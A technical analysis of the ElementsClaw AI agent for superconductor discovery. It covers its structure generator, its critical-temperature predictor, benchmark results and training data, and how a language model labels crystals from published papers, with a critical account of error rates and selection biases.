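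The closest substitute for Elements-E is a version of EquiformerV2 with 87 million parameters, trained on much of the same data. Its average error is 0.020 eV per atom, compared with 0.017 for the best model in the ranking. DFT confirmed 92% of the crystals it classified as stable, and it found 91% of those that are stable according to DFT. If Elements-E is about as good, its typical error is around two fifths of the agent's 0.05 limit. It is then fairly safe to assume that a compound predicted at 0.01 above the hull is within the limit, but a prediction of 0.04 is too close to the limit to rely on.

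### Elements-G: from noise to a crystal

Elements-G, the structure generator, is a diffusion model, a type of model that many image generators also use. During training, the program adds increasing amounts of noise to known crystals until the original arrangement is gone, and the network learns to remove the noise at every level. To generate a new crystal, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. The general training had already taught the network to undo small shifts, so fine-tuning had to extend this to complete disorder. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on MP-20, a set of 45,231 stable crystals with at most 20 atoms in the unit cell.

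For HfZrRe4, the cell holds 12 atoms, and their elements stay fixed throughout. The program first draws a random cell, roughly a cube whose volume grows with the number of atoms, and scatters the atoms around its centre. Then it repeats two moves many times:

1. The network estimates the noise in the atomic positions. The program shifts the atoms a little way against it and adds a small random kick, which helps them to escape poor arrangements.
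2. The network makes a fresh estimate for both the atoms and the cell, and the program adjusts both.

Atoms can drift outside the cell during this process. At the end, the program moves each one back inside by a whole number of cell lengths, which leaves the repeating crystal unchanged.

Diffusion models usually start from noise centred on zero, but a cell with edges close to zero has almost no volume. The atoms and their copies would pile up on top of each other, and the graph would have far too many connections. The choice of starting cell avoids this. The program adds noise to positions measured in ordinary distances, whereas earlier generators such as DiffCSP and Microsoft's MatterGen add it to positions expressed as fractions of the cell's edges. Li and colleagues chose distances because the general training had used them, which let them reuse the heads that predict the noise.

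Li and colleagues tested the generator by giving it formulas of crystals it had not seen and counting how often it reproduced the known structure. It succeeded for 66.4% of the MP-20 test crystals and 24.95% of those in MPTS-52, which has cells of up to 52 atoms. The best earlier methods reached 64.35% and 22.71%, and DiffCSP, whose general approach the generator follows, reached 51.49% and 12.19%. Li and colleagues credit the improvement over DiffCSP to the general training, but they also changed the network, the starting noise and the coordinates, and they don't separate these effects.

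These tests accept fairly loose matches, with a tolerance of 30% on the lengths of the cell's edges and 10 degrees on its angles. Even so, the generator misses a third of small crystals and three quarters of larger ones. Some misses may be other real forms of the same compound. The agent's 12-atom hafnium–zirconium–rhenium formulas fall in the range where the generator does best, but X-ray measurements would be needed to check whether it got any of their structures right.

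### The 22 benchmark tasks

Li and colleagues claim superior performance across 22 tasks. Eight of them are two properties of small molecules from a dataset called QM9, four properties of crystals from a collection called Matbench, and the two structure-generation tests. Elements came first in six of the eight:

| Task | Elements | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules: highest filled electron level (error, meV) | 10 | 13.4 (GotenNet) |
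| Molecules: lowest empty electron level (error, meV) | 8.9 | 12.2 (GotenNet) |
| Crystals: metal or not (score, higher is better) | 0.963 | 0.952 (CGCNN) |
| Crystals: band gap (error, eV) | 0.151 | 0.156 (coGN) |
| Perovskite crystals: formation energy (error, eV per cell) | 0.0274 | 0.0269 (coGN) |
| Crystals: refractive index (error) | 0.294 | 0.271 (MODNet) |
| Known structures recovered, up to 20 atoms | 66.4% | 64.35% (CrysBFN) |
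| Known structures recovered, up to 52 atoms | 24.95% | 22.71% (CrystalFlow) |

Elements has a substantial lead on molecules, with an error about a quarter lower than the previous best. On crystals, most of the differences are small, whether Elements is ahead or behind. The refractive index results vary by about 0.07 between test runs, so the gap to MODNet means little. For perovskites, the table in the supplement also lists SchNet, a much older network, at 0.0269, which would put Elements in third place. But SchNet's scores for perovskites and refractive index in that table are identical to coGN's, so this may be a copying error.

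The other 14 tasks come from *DPA-2*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier atomic model. In each task, the models predict energies and forces for a set of disturbed structures of one type, such as copper, tin, alloys, water or drug-like molecules. Elements was best at predicting forces on 13 sets and second on atomic clusters. For energies, it was best on nine sets, tied for first on one, and second on copper (tied with another model), tungsten and water.

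On the remaining set, ferroelectric crystals, its energy error was 2.7 meV per atom, compared with 0.6 for the best model. All six other models did better, though Li and colleagues call the shortfall on sets like this marginal.

EquiformerV2 is one of those six. Its energy error was 19.1 meV per atom for titanium, against 3.8 for Elements, and 46.8 for tungsten, against 4.4. The two networks share most of their design, so Elements' general training and larger size probably account for much of the gap. However, the six models are becoming dated. Zhang and colleagues published their comparison in 2024, and a descendant of their model, DPA-4.1, now leads Matbench Discovery.

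### What the scores say about superconductivity

None of the 22 tasks involves Tc or electron–phonon coupling. Two are somewhat relevant to superconductivity, since a good candidate should be a metal with no band gap, but most metals that pass this test won't superconduct at any useful temperature. The scores on energies, forces and structures support the tools that judge stability and generate crystals, which matters because a predicted Tc is useless if the compound cannot exist.

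Energy is a particularly poor proxy for superconductivity. In a superconductor with a Tc of a few kelvin, pairing lowers the energy by less than 0.001 meV per atom, while Elements' errors on the 14 sets range from 0.8 to 9.1 meV. Eliminating these errors would not help, because standard DFT computes the ordinary state of a metal and leaves out pairing. Anything Elements learned about superconductors in the general stage came indirectly, from features of structure and bonding that also influence pairing.

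Vibrations are the most obvious such feature, and the ranking is a reason for caution about them. Matbench Discovery tests whether a model's forces are smooth enough to yield a crystal's vibrations and, from those, how well the crystal conducts heat. The error ranges from 0 to 2. The leading models score around 0.1, but the 87-million-parameter EquiformerV2 scores 1.77, which puts it in 42nd place overall despite its good results on stability. It predicts forces with a separate head instead of deriving them from the slope of the energy. All four ranked models that predict forces this way score between 1.68 and 1.77.

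Elements has a separate force head too, so vibrations computed from its forces could be just as inaccurate. ElementsClaw avoids this problem by using Elements-T to estimate λ and an average vibration frequency directly from the structure, without computing the vibrations. Elements-T was trained on crystals for which physicists had already done the full calculation.

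## Predicting critical temperature without a complete theory

ElementsClaw works without a complete theory of superconductivity by starting from the superconductors that existing theory covers. Physicists can calculate Tc for these conventional superconductors, and Elements-T learns from thousands of such calculations. Elements-C then learns from published experiments on compounds, which corrects some of the errors in the calculations. Finally, the team makes a few of the best candidates and measures them.

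For conventional superconductors, ElementsClaw speeds up a search that physicists could already do slowly. In *Sampling the Whole Materials Space for Conventional Superconducting Materials* (2023), Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques consider the physics of these materials well understood and the theories good enough for quantitative predictions. Elements-T was trained partly on their calculations. There are no reliable calculations to train on for cuprates and iron-based superconductors, and the agent does not provide a substitute.

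### The McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula

The calculated temperatures come from a formula that William McMillan published in 1968 and Philip Allen and Robert Dynes revised in 1975:

Tc = (ω_log / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ* (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

Two of its three inputs come from the Eliashberg function, α²F(ω), which describes how strongly electrons interact with vibrations at each frequency ω.

- λ, the electron–phonon coupling, is twice the area under the curve α²F(ω)/ω. Dividing by ω gives slow vibrations more weight.
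- ω_log is the average vibration frequency, taken on a logarithmic scale and weighted by the same curve. Physicists usually convert it to a temperature, and 200 K corresponds to about 4 trillion vibrations per second.
- μ* stands for the repulsion between electrons. It is small, because the lattice responds slowly and the paired electrons can keep apart. Most researchers choose a value of about 0.1 instead of calculating it.

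In the denominator of the exponent, the repulsion is subtracted from the attraction. The numerator grows with λ because the same vibrations also make the electrons effectively heavier, which offsets part of the benefit of stronger attraction. With μ* at 0.10, the denominator reaches zero when λ falls to about 0.11, and below that the formula predicts no superconductivity.

Suppose a material has an average frequency of 200 K and a μ* of 0.10. The formula then gives:

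| λ | Tc (K) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 9.4 |
| 1.0 | 13.9 |

Increasing λ by a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.7, raises Tc by half. The agent keeps crystals with a predicted Tc above 4 K. This material reaches that threshold at a λ between 0.57 and 0.58, so a small error in λ can change whether the agent keeps a candidate. Errors in the frequency matter less, because Tc is proportional to it.

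The predicted Tc also depends on the choice of μ*. Choudhary and Garrity (2022), in *Designing High-Tc Superconductors with BCS-inspired Screening, Density Functional Theory and Deep-learning*, tried values from 0.03 to 0.18 and settled on 0.09, which gave the best match to the measured temperatures of 14 known superconductors. Raising μ* to 0.12 reduced the number of materials in their database with a Tc of at least 5 K by 29%, and raising it to 0.15 reduced the number by 43.5%. The order of the materials stayed largely the same, so μ* affects a ranking by Tc much less than it affects the number of materials above a threshold.

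### Where the computed examples come from

Elements-T was trained on 1,227 Tc values from JARVIS, a public database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Choudhary and Garrity calculated the values in this part of the database, which covered 1,058 materials when they published. They started with 17,419 materials and kept those with stiff lattices, which vibrate fast, and many electrons available for pairing. They then ran the full calculation only on crystals with at most five atoms in the unit cell. In 626 of the 1,058 materials, the atoms would return to their places after a small push, and 105 of those materials had a calculated Tc of at least 5 K.

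Elements-T was trained to predict λ and the average frequency using 8,241 structures for which Cerqueira and colleagues had calculated these values. They began with compounds on or near the convex hull and removed magnetic materials, semiconductors and soft lattices. Their main set has 6,912 crystals, with an average λ of 0.37 and an average frequency of 229 K. A crystal with these average values would have a Tc of about 0.6 K at a μ* of 0.10. About a tenth of the crystals in the set have a Tc above 5 K, and 3% have one above 10 K.

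Only two crystals in the set had a calculated Tc above 40 K, which suggests that a search of this kind will find few such materials. The highest values in the training data are also the least trustworthy, because most of the apparent outliers turned out to be false positives. These crystals had a vibration close to instability, with a frequency near zero. The formula for λ divides by the frequency, so such a vibration makes λ very large.

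Rhenium's group in the periodic table ranks second in how often it gives a calculated Tc above 5 K, behind the group of chromium, molybdenum and tungsten. The team's own compounds are all rich in rhenium, so the agent's choice of rhenium may partly repeat a pattern already visible in the calculations.

Both sets consist mainly of small, symmetric crystals, because the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of atoms. Cerqueira and colleagues limited their main set to eight atoms per cell and left out the three least symmetric crystal systems (orthorhombic, monoclinic and triclinic). A later round added 114 orthorhombic and tetragonal compounds with at most five atoms per cell. An average error over a random sample of these data is therefore a poor guide to the error on large or irregular crystals, yet the agent applies Elements-T to both. HfZrRe4 has 12 atoms in its cell and Hf21Re25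 has at least 46. Elements-T may still handle them well if their atoms are surrounded much as they would be in smaller crystals, and the general training did include larger cells.

### How far the calculations miss the measurements

Choudhary and Garrity compared their calculated temperatures with measured ones for 14 superconductors at or near ordinary pressure. Six of them show the range:

| Material | Measured Tc (K) | Calculated Tc (K) |
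|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lead | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Niobium | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| Magnesium diboride | 39 | 33.0 |
| Nb3Al | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Vanadium | 5.3 | 18.3 |

The average error over all 14 was 3.3 K, and vanadium alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total error. This is probably because the calculations leave out spin fluctuations, in which the magnetic directions of neighbouring electrons briefly line up. These fluctuations work against pairing and are strong in vanadium.

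The calculations also used coarse settings. To get λ, a program samples the possible patterns of vibration on a grid, and Choudhary and Garrity used grids as small as 2 × 2 × 2. They argue that this is good enough for a first screening, with finer calculations to follow on the best candidates. Cerqueira and colleagues call the grid "severely underconverged", meaning that a finer one could change the answer considerably. Elements-T learned its critical temperatures from these JARVIS values, so even if it reproduced them perfectly, it would still miss measured temperatures by about 3 K on average.

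### How Elements-T learns

The ElementsClaw team fine-tuned Elements to predict ten properties at once: Tc, λ, the average frequency, the band gap and six transport properties. The transport properties describe how well a material conducts electricity and heat, and how much voltage it produces when one end is warmer than the other. The data for the band gap and transport properties also come from JARVIS.

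Predicting these properties together lets the network use more data. The training data has nearly seven times as many structures with a calculated λ as with a Tc. Both predictions use the same internal layers, so what the network learns about coupling can improve its estimate of Tc. The team still weighted errors in Tc most heavily in training, at 20, compared with 5 each for λ and the band gap and 1 for each of the others.

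Most crystals have values for only some of the ten properties. The training program fills the gaps with zeros so that every list has the same length, then leaves those entries out when it computes the error. Without this masking, the network would be trained to predict a Tc of zero for thousands of crystals whose Tc nobody had calculated.

A drawback of masking is that Elements-T learns to recognise insulators but trains on hardly any examples in which an insulator has a Tc of zero. The band-gap data include many insulators, which don't superconduct, but give no Tc for them, and the crystals that do have a Tc were chosen for their metallic properties. The agent uses Elements-C to compensate.

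The last change is that Elements-T averages the numbers it computes for each atom, whereas Elements adds them up to predict energy. Energy grows with the size of the cell, but Tc doesn't. The same crystal can be described with a cell of 6 atoms or a doubled cell of 12. An average gives the same Tc for both, while a sum would give twice the Tc for the larger cell.

### An error of about 1 kelvin against calculated values

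The team trained Elements-T on a random four fifths of the calculated data and tested it on the rest. Its predictions differed from the calculated Tc by 0.992 K on average, with an R² of 0.816. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

To see how much the general training and the size of the network contributed, the team also trained two versions from scratch. All the figures below are average errors, and the supplement rounds the main result slightly differently, to 0.98 K:

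| Version | λ | Average frequency (K) | Tc, predicted directly (K) | Tc, through the formula (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million parameters, no general training | 0.13 | 29.8 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| 1 billion parameters, no general training | 0.11 | 26.2 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 1 billion parameters, with general training | 0.08 | 23.8 | 0.98 | 1.16 |

Enlarging the network cut the direct error by 21%, and adding the general training cut it by another 22%. For band gaps, general training had mattered far more than size. The general training helped least with the average frequency, cutting the error by only 9%. This is surprising because vibrations depend on the forces between atoms, and a large part of that training was predicting forces.

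Most materials in these data have a low Tc, so even an error of 1 K is significant. Cerqueira and colleagues give an average Tc of 2.72 K for Choudhary and Garrity's training data, so a program that always predicted zero would have an average error of about 2.7 K on similar data. Elements-T's error is nearly two thirds lower. Choudhary and Garrity's network had an error of 1.84 K, though on an earlier and smaller version of the database.

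The random split also makes the test easier than real use. The data contain families of crystals with the same structure but different elements, including more than a thousand Heusler compounds. When some members of a family are in the training set and others in the test set, the network can do well by interpolating between similar compounds.

Errors are also likely to be larger for the crystals that the agent selects. Cerqueira and colleagues trained their own network, used it to pick compounds with a predicted Tc above 5 K, and then ran the full calculation on them. For these compounds, the average Tc was 8.07 K and the average error was 2.74 K, even though the network had learned from the same kind of calculation. Of 1,349 stable compounds, 830 had a calculated Tc above 5 K. ElementsClaw skips the full calculation and goes from the network's predictions to the literature and the laboratory,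 which saves a great deal of computation but leaves more false positives to rule out in later steps.

赵, like other news reports on the announcement, gives the average error as within 1 K without mentioning that the comparison is with calculated temperatures. Readers would naturally assume that the comparison is with measured temperatures. The calculations differ from measured values by 3.3 K on well-known materials.

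### Predicting Tc directly or through the formula

Elements-T can predict Tc directly, or it can predict λ and the average frequency, which a program then puts into the formula. Direct prediction was more accurate in all three versions, and the agent uses it for its 4 K threshold.

The formula route magnifies errors in λ. The material in the earlier example, with a frequency of 200 K and a true λ of 0.6, has a Tc of 4.6 K. If the network's prediction of λ is off by 0.08, its average error, the formula gives 2.8 K or 6.5 K.

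Choudhary and Garrity found the reverse. Their network did better when it predicted the Eliashberg function first and they calculated λ, the average frequency and Tc from it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the whole function contains much more detail than λ and one average frequency. Choudhary and Garrity also had fewer examples and a different network.

The team's comparison takes its Tc values from JARVIS and its λ values from Cerqueira and colleagues, who used finer grids. Even if a predicted λ matched the second source exactly, it could give a different Tc from the one JARVIS lists for the same crystal. Part of the difference between 0.98 and 1.16 K may therefore come from disagreement between the sources rather than from the choice of route.

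A practical advantage of the formula route is that a physicist can inspect its inputs. A predicted Tc of about 14 K is more believable with a λ of 1 and a frequency of 200 K than with a λ of 3 and a frequency of 80 K, because the second pair would suggest a lattice close to instability. The agent could check the two routes against each other with almost no extra work, but its stored procedures don't include this.

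As further evidence that Elements-T has learned real physics, the team plotted the network's internal description of each crystal on a flat map and found that crystals with a high Tc clustered in one region. This evidence is weak because training adjusts the internal description until Tc can be read off from it, so some clustering would appear in almost any network that fits its training data.

### Tests against measured temperatures

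The team also tested Elements on measured critical temperatures, using the ordered crystals in SuperCon3D. For this test they trained a separate version, which the agent does not use in its search. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, which suits a dataset where temperatures range from below 1 K to above 100 K. Elements had an average error of 0.732, compared with 0.755 for the best of seven other networks. When the team also trained it to predict calculated Tc values, the error fell to 0.703 and the R² rose from 0.505 to 0.548. If the logarithm is natural, as the size of the R² suggests, an error of 0.7 corresponds to a factor of two, so a typical prediction for a superconductor with a measured Tc of 10 K would be about 5 or 20 K.

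The network's lead over the others is uncertain because results varied more between the ten rounds than between the models. The improvement from adding calculated values is also within that range, though it is plausible because the calculations provide cleaner examples of conventional superconductors. An R² of about 0.5 means that about half the variation in measured Tc remains unexplained, even for a network trained on measurements.

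The 66 superconductors that the agent found in the literature, and that SuperCon3D lacks, allow a more direct check of Elements-T. The team lists a predicted and a measured Tc for each. The two differ by 5.2 K on average, and half the predictions are off by more than about 3.3 K. The prediction is too high for 50 of the 66.

Selection explains part of this. The agent only looked up crystals with a predicted Tc above 4 K, so only an underestimate could remove a superconductor from the list. A few entries also exist only under pressure. However, some of the largest errors seem to be inherited from the calculations. Elements-T predicts 33.8 K for one hexagonal form of MoN, against a measured 5 K. Choudhary and Garrity name a hexagonal MoN among their best candidates, so Elements-T may be repeating a training example. It predicts 19 K for VRu, a compound of vanadium and ruthenium, against a measured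 4.2 K. The calculation for pure vanadium has a similar error.

With errors this large, a predicted Tc of 7 K is poor evidence that a compound superconducts at 7 K. Elements-T is more useful for ranking compounds. Among the 543 already known either to superconduct or not to, the share that superconduct rises with the predicted Tc.

### A full calculation for one candidate

The team also ran the full first-principles calculation on Zr2VRe3, for which Elements-T had predicted 11.07 K. They let the atoms settle into their lowest-energy positions, then calculated the vibrations and the coupling on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid, which has eight times as many points as the smallest grid used for the JARVIS values. They put the results into the formula with a μ* of 0.10. The calculation supported the prediction that the compound should superconduct, but laboratory tests showed no bulk superconductivity.

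Because the full calculation agreed with Elements-T, the error probably lies in something both leave out rather than in the network. The team attributes it to magnetic vanadium atoms. It also lists defects, impurities and small departures from the ideal composition as general reasons why calculations and samples disagree. Finer grids or more training examples of the same kind would not correct for any of these effects.

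The team presents the failure as an argument for Elements-C, which is trained on experimental results and could in principle capture effects that the calculations miss. But Elements-C gave this compound a score of 0.986, so it didn't correct the error in this case. One compound is also too small a sample to show how often Elements-T and a full calculation agree.

### What the agent cannot judge well

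Elements-T returns a Tc for any crystal, including those to which the formula doesn't apply. For a cuprate or an iron-based superconductor, this is at best an estimate of the Tc that vibrations alone would produce, and the true Tc can be many times higher. The usual approximations in DFT also fail for these materials, so the inputs to the formula would be wrong even if the formula applied. The team suggests adding data from more accurate methods, which need far more computation.

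A new unconventional superconductor could therefore be filtered out at the first step, with a predicted Tc below 4 K, before a language model reads anything about it. The version trained on SuperCon3D learned from measured cuprates and might recognise a close relative of one, but it would have no basis for recognising a new family.

Elements-T makes the opposite error with magnetic compounds, which it tends to rate too highly. In a conventional superconductor, the two electrons of a pair have opposite spins, so they act like small magnets pointing in opposite directions. A magnetic atom pushes the two spins differently and can break the pair. Cerqueira and colleagues removed compounds with a magnetic moment from their data, and Choudhary and Garrity treated every material as nonmagnetic in their calculations. Elements-T therefore has no examples of magnetism destroying superconductivity to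 learn from.

The effect extends to compounds that are close to being magnetic. Cerqueira and colleagues calculate a Tc above 5 K for 30% of the chromium compounds in their main set, the highest share they mention for any metal, but they caution that they did not consider spin fluctuations. A network trained on these values will favour chromium. Elements-T predicts a Tc of 14 K for Cr3Os, one of the 66 superconductors from the literature, but the measured value is 4 K. A simple remedy would be to run a magnetic calculation that takes little compute on each final candidate before anyone synthesizes it.

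High-pressure hydrides are mostly conventional superconductors, so the theory does cover them. Choudhary and Garrity's method gives 190 K for LaH10 at 250 gigapascals. But the network's training data describe crystals at ordinary pressure, and include few examples with a known λ or Tc in which atoms are squeezed as close together as they are in these hydrides. Its predictions for the hydrides among the 66 are erratic. It predicts 6.6 K for BaH12, which has a measured Tc of 20 K, and 20.7 K for PrH9, which has a measured Tc of 9 K. The agent also rejects any compound that needs more than 5 gigapascals to make, and its stability check compares energies at ordinary pressure, where most of these hydrides would decompose.

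Crystals that are unstable against their own vibrations are harder to spot. The forces on the atoms can be zero even when a small push would send the whole structure into a different arrangement, as with a ball balanced on a ridge. The full calculation detects this instability, which ruled out 432 of Choudhary and Garrity's 1,058 materials. Elements-T doesn't calculate vibrations, and neither of the agent's two stored procedures tests for the instability. Such a crystal can therefore pass the energy check with a high predicted Tc, although a laboratory could never make it in that form.

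## How the agent reads published experiments

Elements-T's predictions often differ from measured temperatures by several kelvin, so the agent checks what laboratories have already found before it treats a crystal as a candidate. A language model reads journal articles and labels each crystal as a superconductor, a non-superconductor or unverified.

The agent looked up only the 1,524 structures with a predicted Tc above 4 kelvin, about 2% of the roughly 72,000 in the first screening. It classified 158 as superconductors, 385 as non-superconductors and 981 as unverified.

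Itani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly in *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery*, using language models to extract 78,203 records on 19,058 compositions from the literature. ElementsClaw reads much less, because looking up all 72,000 structures would take nearly 50 times as many searches. But it never looks up a superconductor if Elements-T wrongly puts its Tc below 4 kelvin.

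### One paper at a time, then a joint verdict

For each crystal, the agent retrieves research articles and gives them one by one to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Along with the article, the model receives a short text file that lists the edges of the unit cell and the position of every atom in it. It then answers three questions:

1. Does the article report an experiment showing that this material superconducts, and at what temperature?
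2. Does the structure in the article match the one in the file?
3. How did the researchers make the material, and at what temperature and pressure?

The team's instructions warn against several ways of misreading a paper. Many laboratories measure magnetism with a SQUID (superconducting quantum interference device), so the word "superconducting" can appear in a paper about an ordinary magnet. Authors often quote the Tc of a famous material for comparison, such as 39 kelvin for magnesium diboride. They also report temperatures at which a material becomes magnetic, which are easy to mistake for a Tc.

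The file counts all the atoms in a unit cell, so niobium–tin appears as Nb6Sn2 rather than Nb3Sn, the formula a paper would use. The model has to reduce the file's formula before comparing it with the paper's.

In the second step, the model receives its own notes on all the articles about a crystal and returns one verdict with seven values:

| Value | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Superconducting? | Yes, no, no by common sense, or not proved |
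| Tc | A number or range in kelvin |
| Easy to make? | Yes, no, or not stated |
| Toxic? | Yes or no |
| Structure from MPDS? | Yes or no |
| Formula matches? | Yes or no |
| Note on the structure | Up to 50 words |

The verdict covers all the articles, so one paper with a measured Tc can determine it even if four others never tested for superconductivity. The instructions have no rule for papers that contradict each other.

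The seven values also leave out some details that a physicist would want. Itani and colleagues record the pressure for each measurement, but ElementsClaw has no separate value for this. It also doesn't record whether a laboratory saw zero resistance, expelled magnetic fields or both, although zero resistance alone can come from a thin thread of impurity. The sample's form is missing too. The team's reference for copper nickel nitride (CuNi3N) is a paper on thin films, and its reference for niobium carbide covers nanocrystals enclosed in carbon cages. Both kinds of sample can have a different Tc from an ordinary solid piece.

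### Matching the structure as well as the formula

Like molybdenum nitride, ZrRuP (a compound of zirconium, ruthenium and phosphorus) has polymorphs with different critical temperatures. Its hexagonal form superconducts below 11.6 kelvin and its orthorhombic form below 3.7 kelvin, according to the papers the agent found. If the agent matched papers to crystals by formula, it could assign a temperature to the wrong structure. Elements-T, which uses the structure, correctly predicts a higher temperature for the hexagonal form, with 8.6 kelvin compared to 6.1 kelvin for the orthorhombic form.

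The instructions therefore forbid a "yes" if the structure in the paper has a different crystal system, cell dimensions that differ by more than 5%, or a different arrangement of atoms. The model has to compare the atoms' positions because symmetry and cell dimensions don't fully determine the arrangement. For example, manganese phosphide and iron boride belong to the same symmetry group, but their atoms are arranged differently.

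If only the formula matches, the verdict is "not proved" rather than "no", because a test on one polymorph is weak evidence about another. An unverified crystal can therefore have the same formula as a known superconductor. The team later narrowed the 981 unverified crystals to 53 candidates, which it describes as not previously reported to superconduct. Four of the 53 (NbRu, TaRu, TaBRu and BW) each have the same formula as a superconductor the agent had found in the literature.

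Elements-T predicts a different Tc for each of the four than for its namesake, so the two structures can't be identical. They may be different polymorphs, which would make "unverified" correct, or slightly different measurements of the same polymorph, which the agent should have recognised. The table of the 53 candidates doesn't give their symmetry, so it doesn't show which they are.

### Untested compounds and typical insulators

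Researchers studied most compounds in a structure database to learn how the atoms are arranged, and never cooled the samples to test for superconductivity. The agent is instructed to answer "no" only if someone tested the material and found no superconductivity. If no paper reports a test, or if there is only a theoretical prediction, the agent should answer "not proved".

Distinguishing untested compounds from those that tested negative matters because the untested ones are the ones worth exploring. Hf21Re25, which the laboratory later found to superconduct, was one of the 981 unverified crystals. If the agent had treated a missing test as a negative result, it would have discarded Hf21Re25 and used it as a non-superconducting example to train Elements-C, the classifier built from these labels.

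A strict version of this rule would leave very few insulators with a label, since hardly anyone would test aluminium oxide for superconductivity. The team therefore allows a "no" without a test for materials that basic chemistry identifies as insulators. In such materials, every atom has its most common charge and the charges add up to zero, which leaves no electrons free to carry a current. There are four rules:

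- **Simple oxides:** an oxide of one other element in its most stable charge state, such as magnesium oxide or silicon dioxide.
- **Fluorides:** a compound of fluorine and two other elements, all in their most stable charge states, such as cryolite (Na3AlF6).
- **Salts:** a compound with a known acid group, such as a carbonate, sulphate or phosphate.
- **Other compounds:** three or more elements, all in their most stable charge states, with balanced charges.

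In the mineral spinel (MgAl2O4), for example, magnesium contributes +2, the two aluminium atoms +6 and the four oxygen atoms −8. The charges sum to zero, so the verdict is "no by common sense". In the cuprate superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, yttrium and barium contribute +7 and oxygen −14, so the three copper atoms have to supply the other +7. They can't all have the same whole-number charge, so the rule doesn't apply.

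The team also exempts whole classes of materials from these rules because they contain many superconductors. These classes include metals and alloys, metal nitrides, carbides and borides, copper oxides, and layered compounds of sulphur or selenium.

The rules seem safe for pure compounds at ordinary pressure, but the label can mislead someone who assumes it also covers doped versions. For example, the fourth rule would classify strontium titanate as an insulator. This is correct for the pure crystal, but the material superconducts below about half a kelvin when a few of its oxygen atoms are missing.

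A bigger problem is that the team calls all 385 negatives "verified non-superconductors", even though its procedure allows negatives that nobody has tested. The team doesn't report how many come from experiments and how many from the chemical rules. The share from the rules could be large, because researchers seldom publish a paper just to report that a material doesn't superconduct.

Even a negative result from an experiment only rules out superconductivity down to the lowest temperature the laboratory reached, which in older work was often 4.2 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid helium. A compound with a Tc of 3 kelvin would look like an ordinary metal in such a test. SuperCon has a field for the lowest temperature tested, but the agent's seven values don't include it, so the agent's "no" can mean "not above 4.2 kelvin" for one compound and "not above 0.1 kelvin" for another.

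### Whether a laboratory could make it

The language model also compares the published recipe with what standard laboratory equipment can do. Each method has its own temperature limit:

| Method | Highest temperature |
|---|---|
| Long heating in open air | 1,600 °C |
| Heating in flowing oxygen | 1,150 °C |
| Heating in a sealed quartz tube | 1,200 °C |
| Melting in an electric arc | 3,000 °C |
| Reaction in hot water in a sealed vessel | 210 °C |

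A compound passes if chemists made it at ordinary pressure within one of these limits. It fails if it needs more than 5 gigapascals, or if MPDS marks it as a high-pressure form. The instructions don't cover pressures in between, so it's unclear whether a compound made at 2 gigapascals passes. If the papers give no recipe, the model records that rather than inferring one.

The toxicity check covers only beryllium, mercury and thallium, so the superconductors K2Cr3As3, CdNi3C and V3Pb pass despite containing arsenic, cadmium and lead. Radioactive elements also pass, and the user had to make a separate request to exclude them when narrowing down the candidates.

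Neither check affects whether a crystal counts as a superconductor. The 158 include two beryllium compounds and several materials that exist only at high pressure. The checks matter later, when the team looks for a material to make.

### How many superconductors the language model missed

In *Expert evaluation of LLM world models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2026) evaluated six systems based on language models on high-temperature superconductivity. They write that researchers are still studying how well such systems answer complex questions in specialised fields. ElementsClaw's task is narrower because the model is given the article and only needs to extract a few facts from it, though it can still overlook a fact or invent one.

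To reduce these errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 over the whole set three times and kept every crystal identified as a superconductor in at least one run. People then checked each of these crystals by hand. Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, reviewed the crystals that were still unverified.

The final list has 158 superconductors. The three runs found 143, 144 and 145 of them, or about 91% each, and together they found 154, or 97.5%. The four remaining misses are more than chance would explain. If each run had missed compounds at random, the chance of all three missing a given compound would have been about 1 in 1,400, so the combined list would probably have been complete. Each run missed about ten compounds that another run found, plus the four that no run found. More runs of the same model would probably not have found those four. The team doesn't specify how it found them, but the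 review by Opus 4.6 is the most likely explanation.

In three of the four misses (BW, Zr2Ir and CaSi2), GPT-5.4 did not recognise that two different unit cells described the same crystal structure, even though the instructions warn about this. The agent's file gave the primitive cell, and the paper gave the conventional one. The primitive cell is the smallest possible unit cell, but its edges often meet at awkward angles, so papers usually give a larger conventional cell that shows the symmetry better. For these three compounds, the conventional cell holds twice as many atoms and has different edges.

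The agent could prevent this kind of error with pymatgen, a software library it already has access to. Pymatgen can convert a primitive cell into a conventional one or compare two structures directly. If the agent ran the conversion first, the language model would not have to work out the geometry itself, which it does badly.

The fourth compound, V3Pb, appears in a table in a textbook on superconductivity, and the model simply failed to extract it.

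The team calls these percentages "extraction accuracies", but they reflect only one kind of error, known superconductors that the model missed. They are also somewhat generous, because the total of 158 includes only superconductors that at least one of the team's own methods found. A compound that both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 missed is not counted.

The figures also exclude false positives, which people removed by hand. The team doesn't report how many there were, and anyone who wanted to use the method without human checkers would need that number.

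Wrong negatives are a more serious problem, because the team describes hand checks only for positives, and Opus 4.6 reviewed only unverified crystals. The team also combined the negatives from all three runs, so a mistaken "no" in a single run could be enough to label a crystal negative. Combining the positives finds more superconductors, and the hand check removes the mistakes, but mistaken negatives stay in. A specialist could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of perhaps 50 of the 385 negatives, but the paper doesn't list them.

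The figures also don't cover papers that the agent never retrieved. A compound whose only relevant paper is missing ends up as unverified, just like one that nobody has tested. The team acknowledges that its system may overlook preprints and non-English work, but doesn't report how many articles the agent read per compound or how often it found none.

### The 66 superconductors missing from SuperCon3D

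Of the 158 superconductors, 92 are in SuperCon3D and 66 are not. The 66 cover 62 formulas, because molybdenum nitride appears in three forms, and ZrRuP and ZrRh each appear in two.

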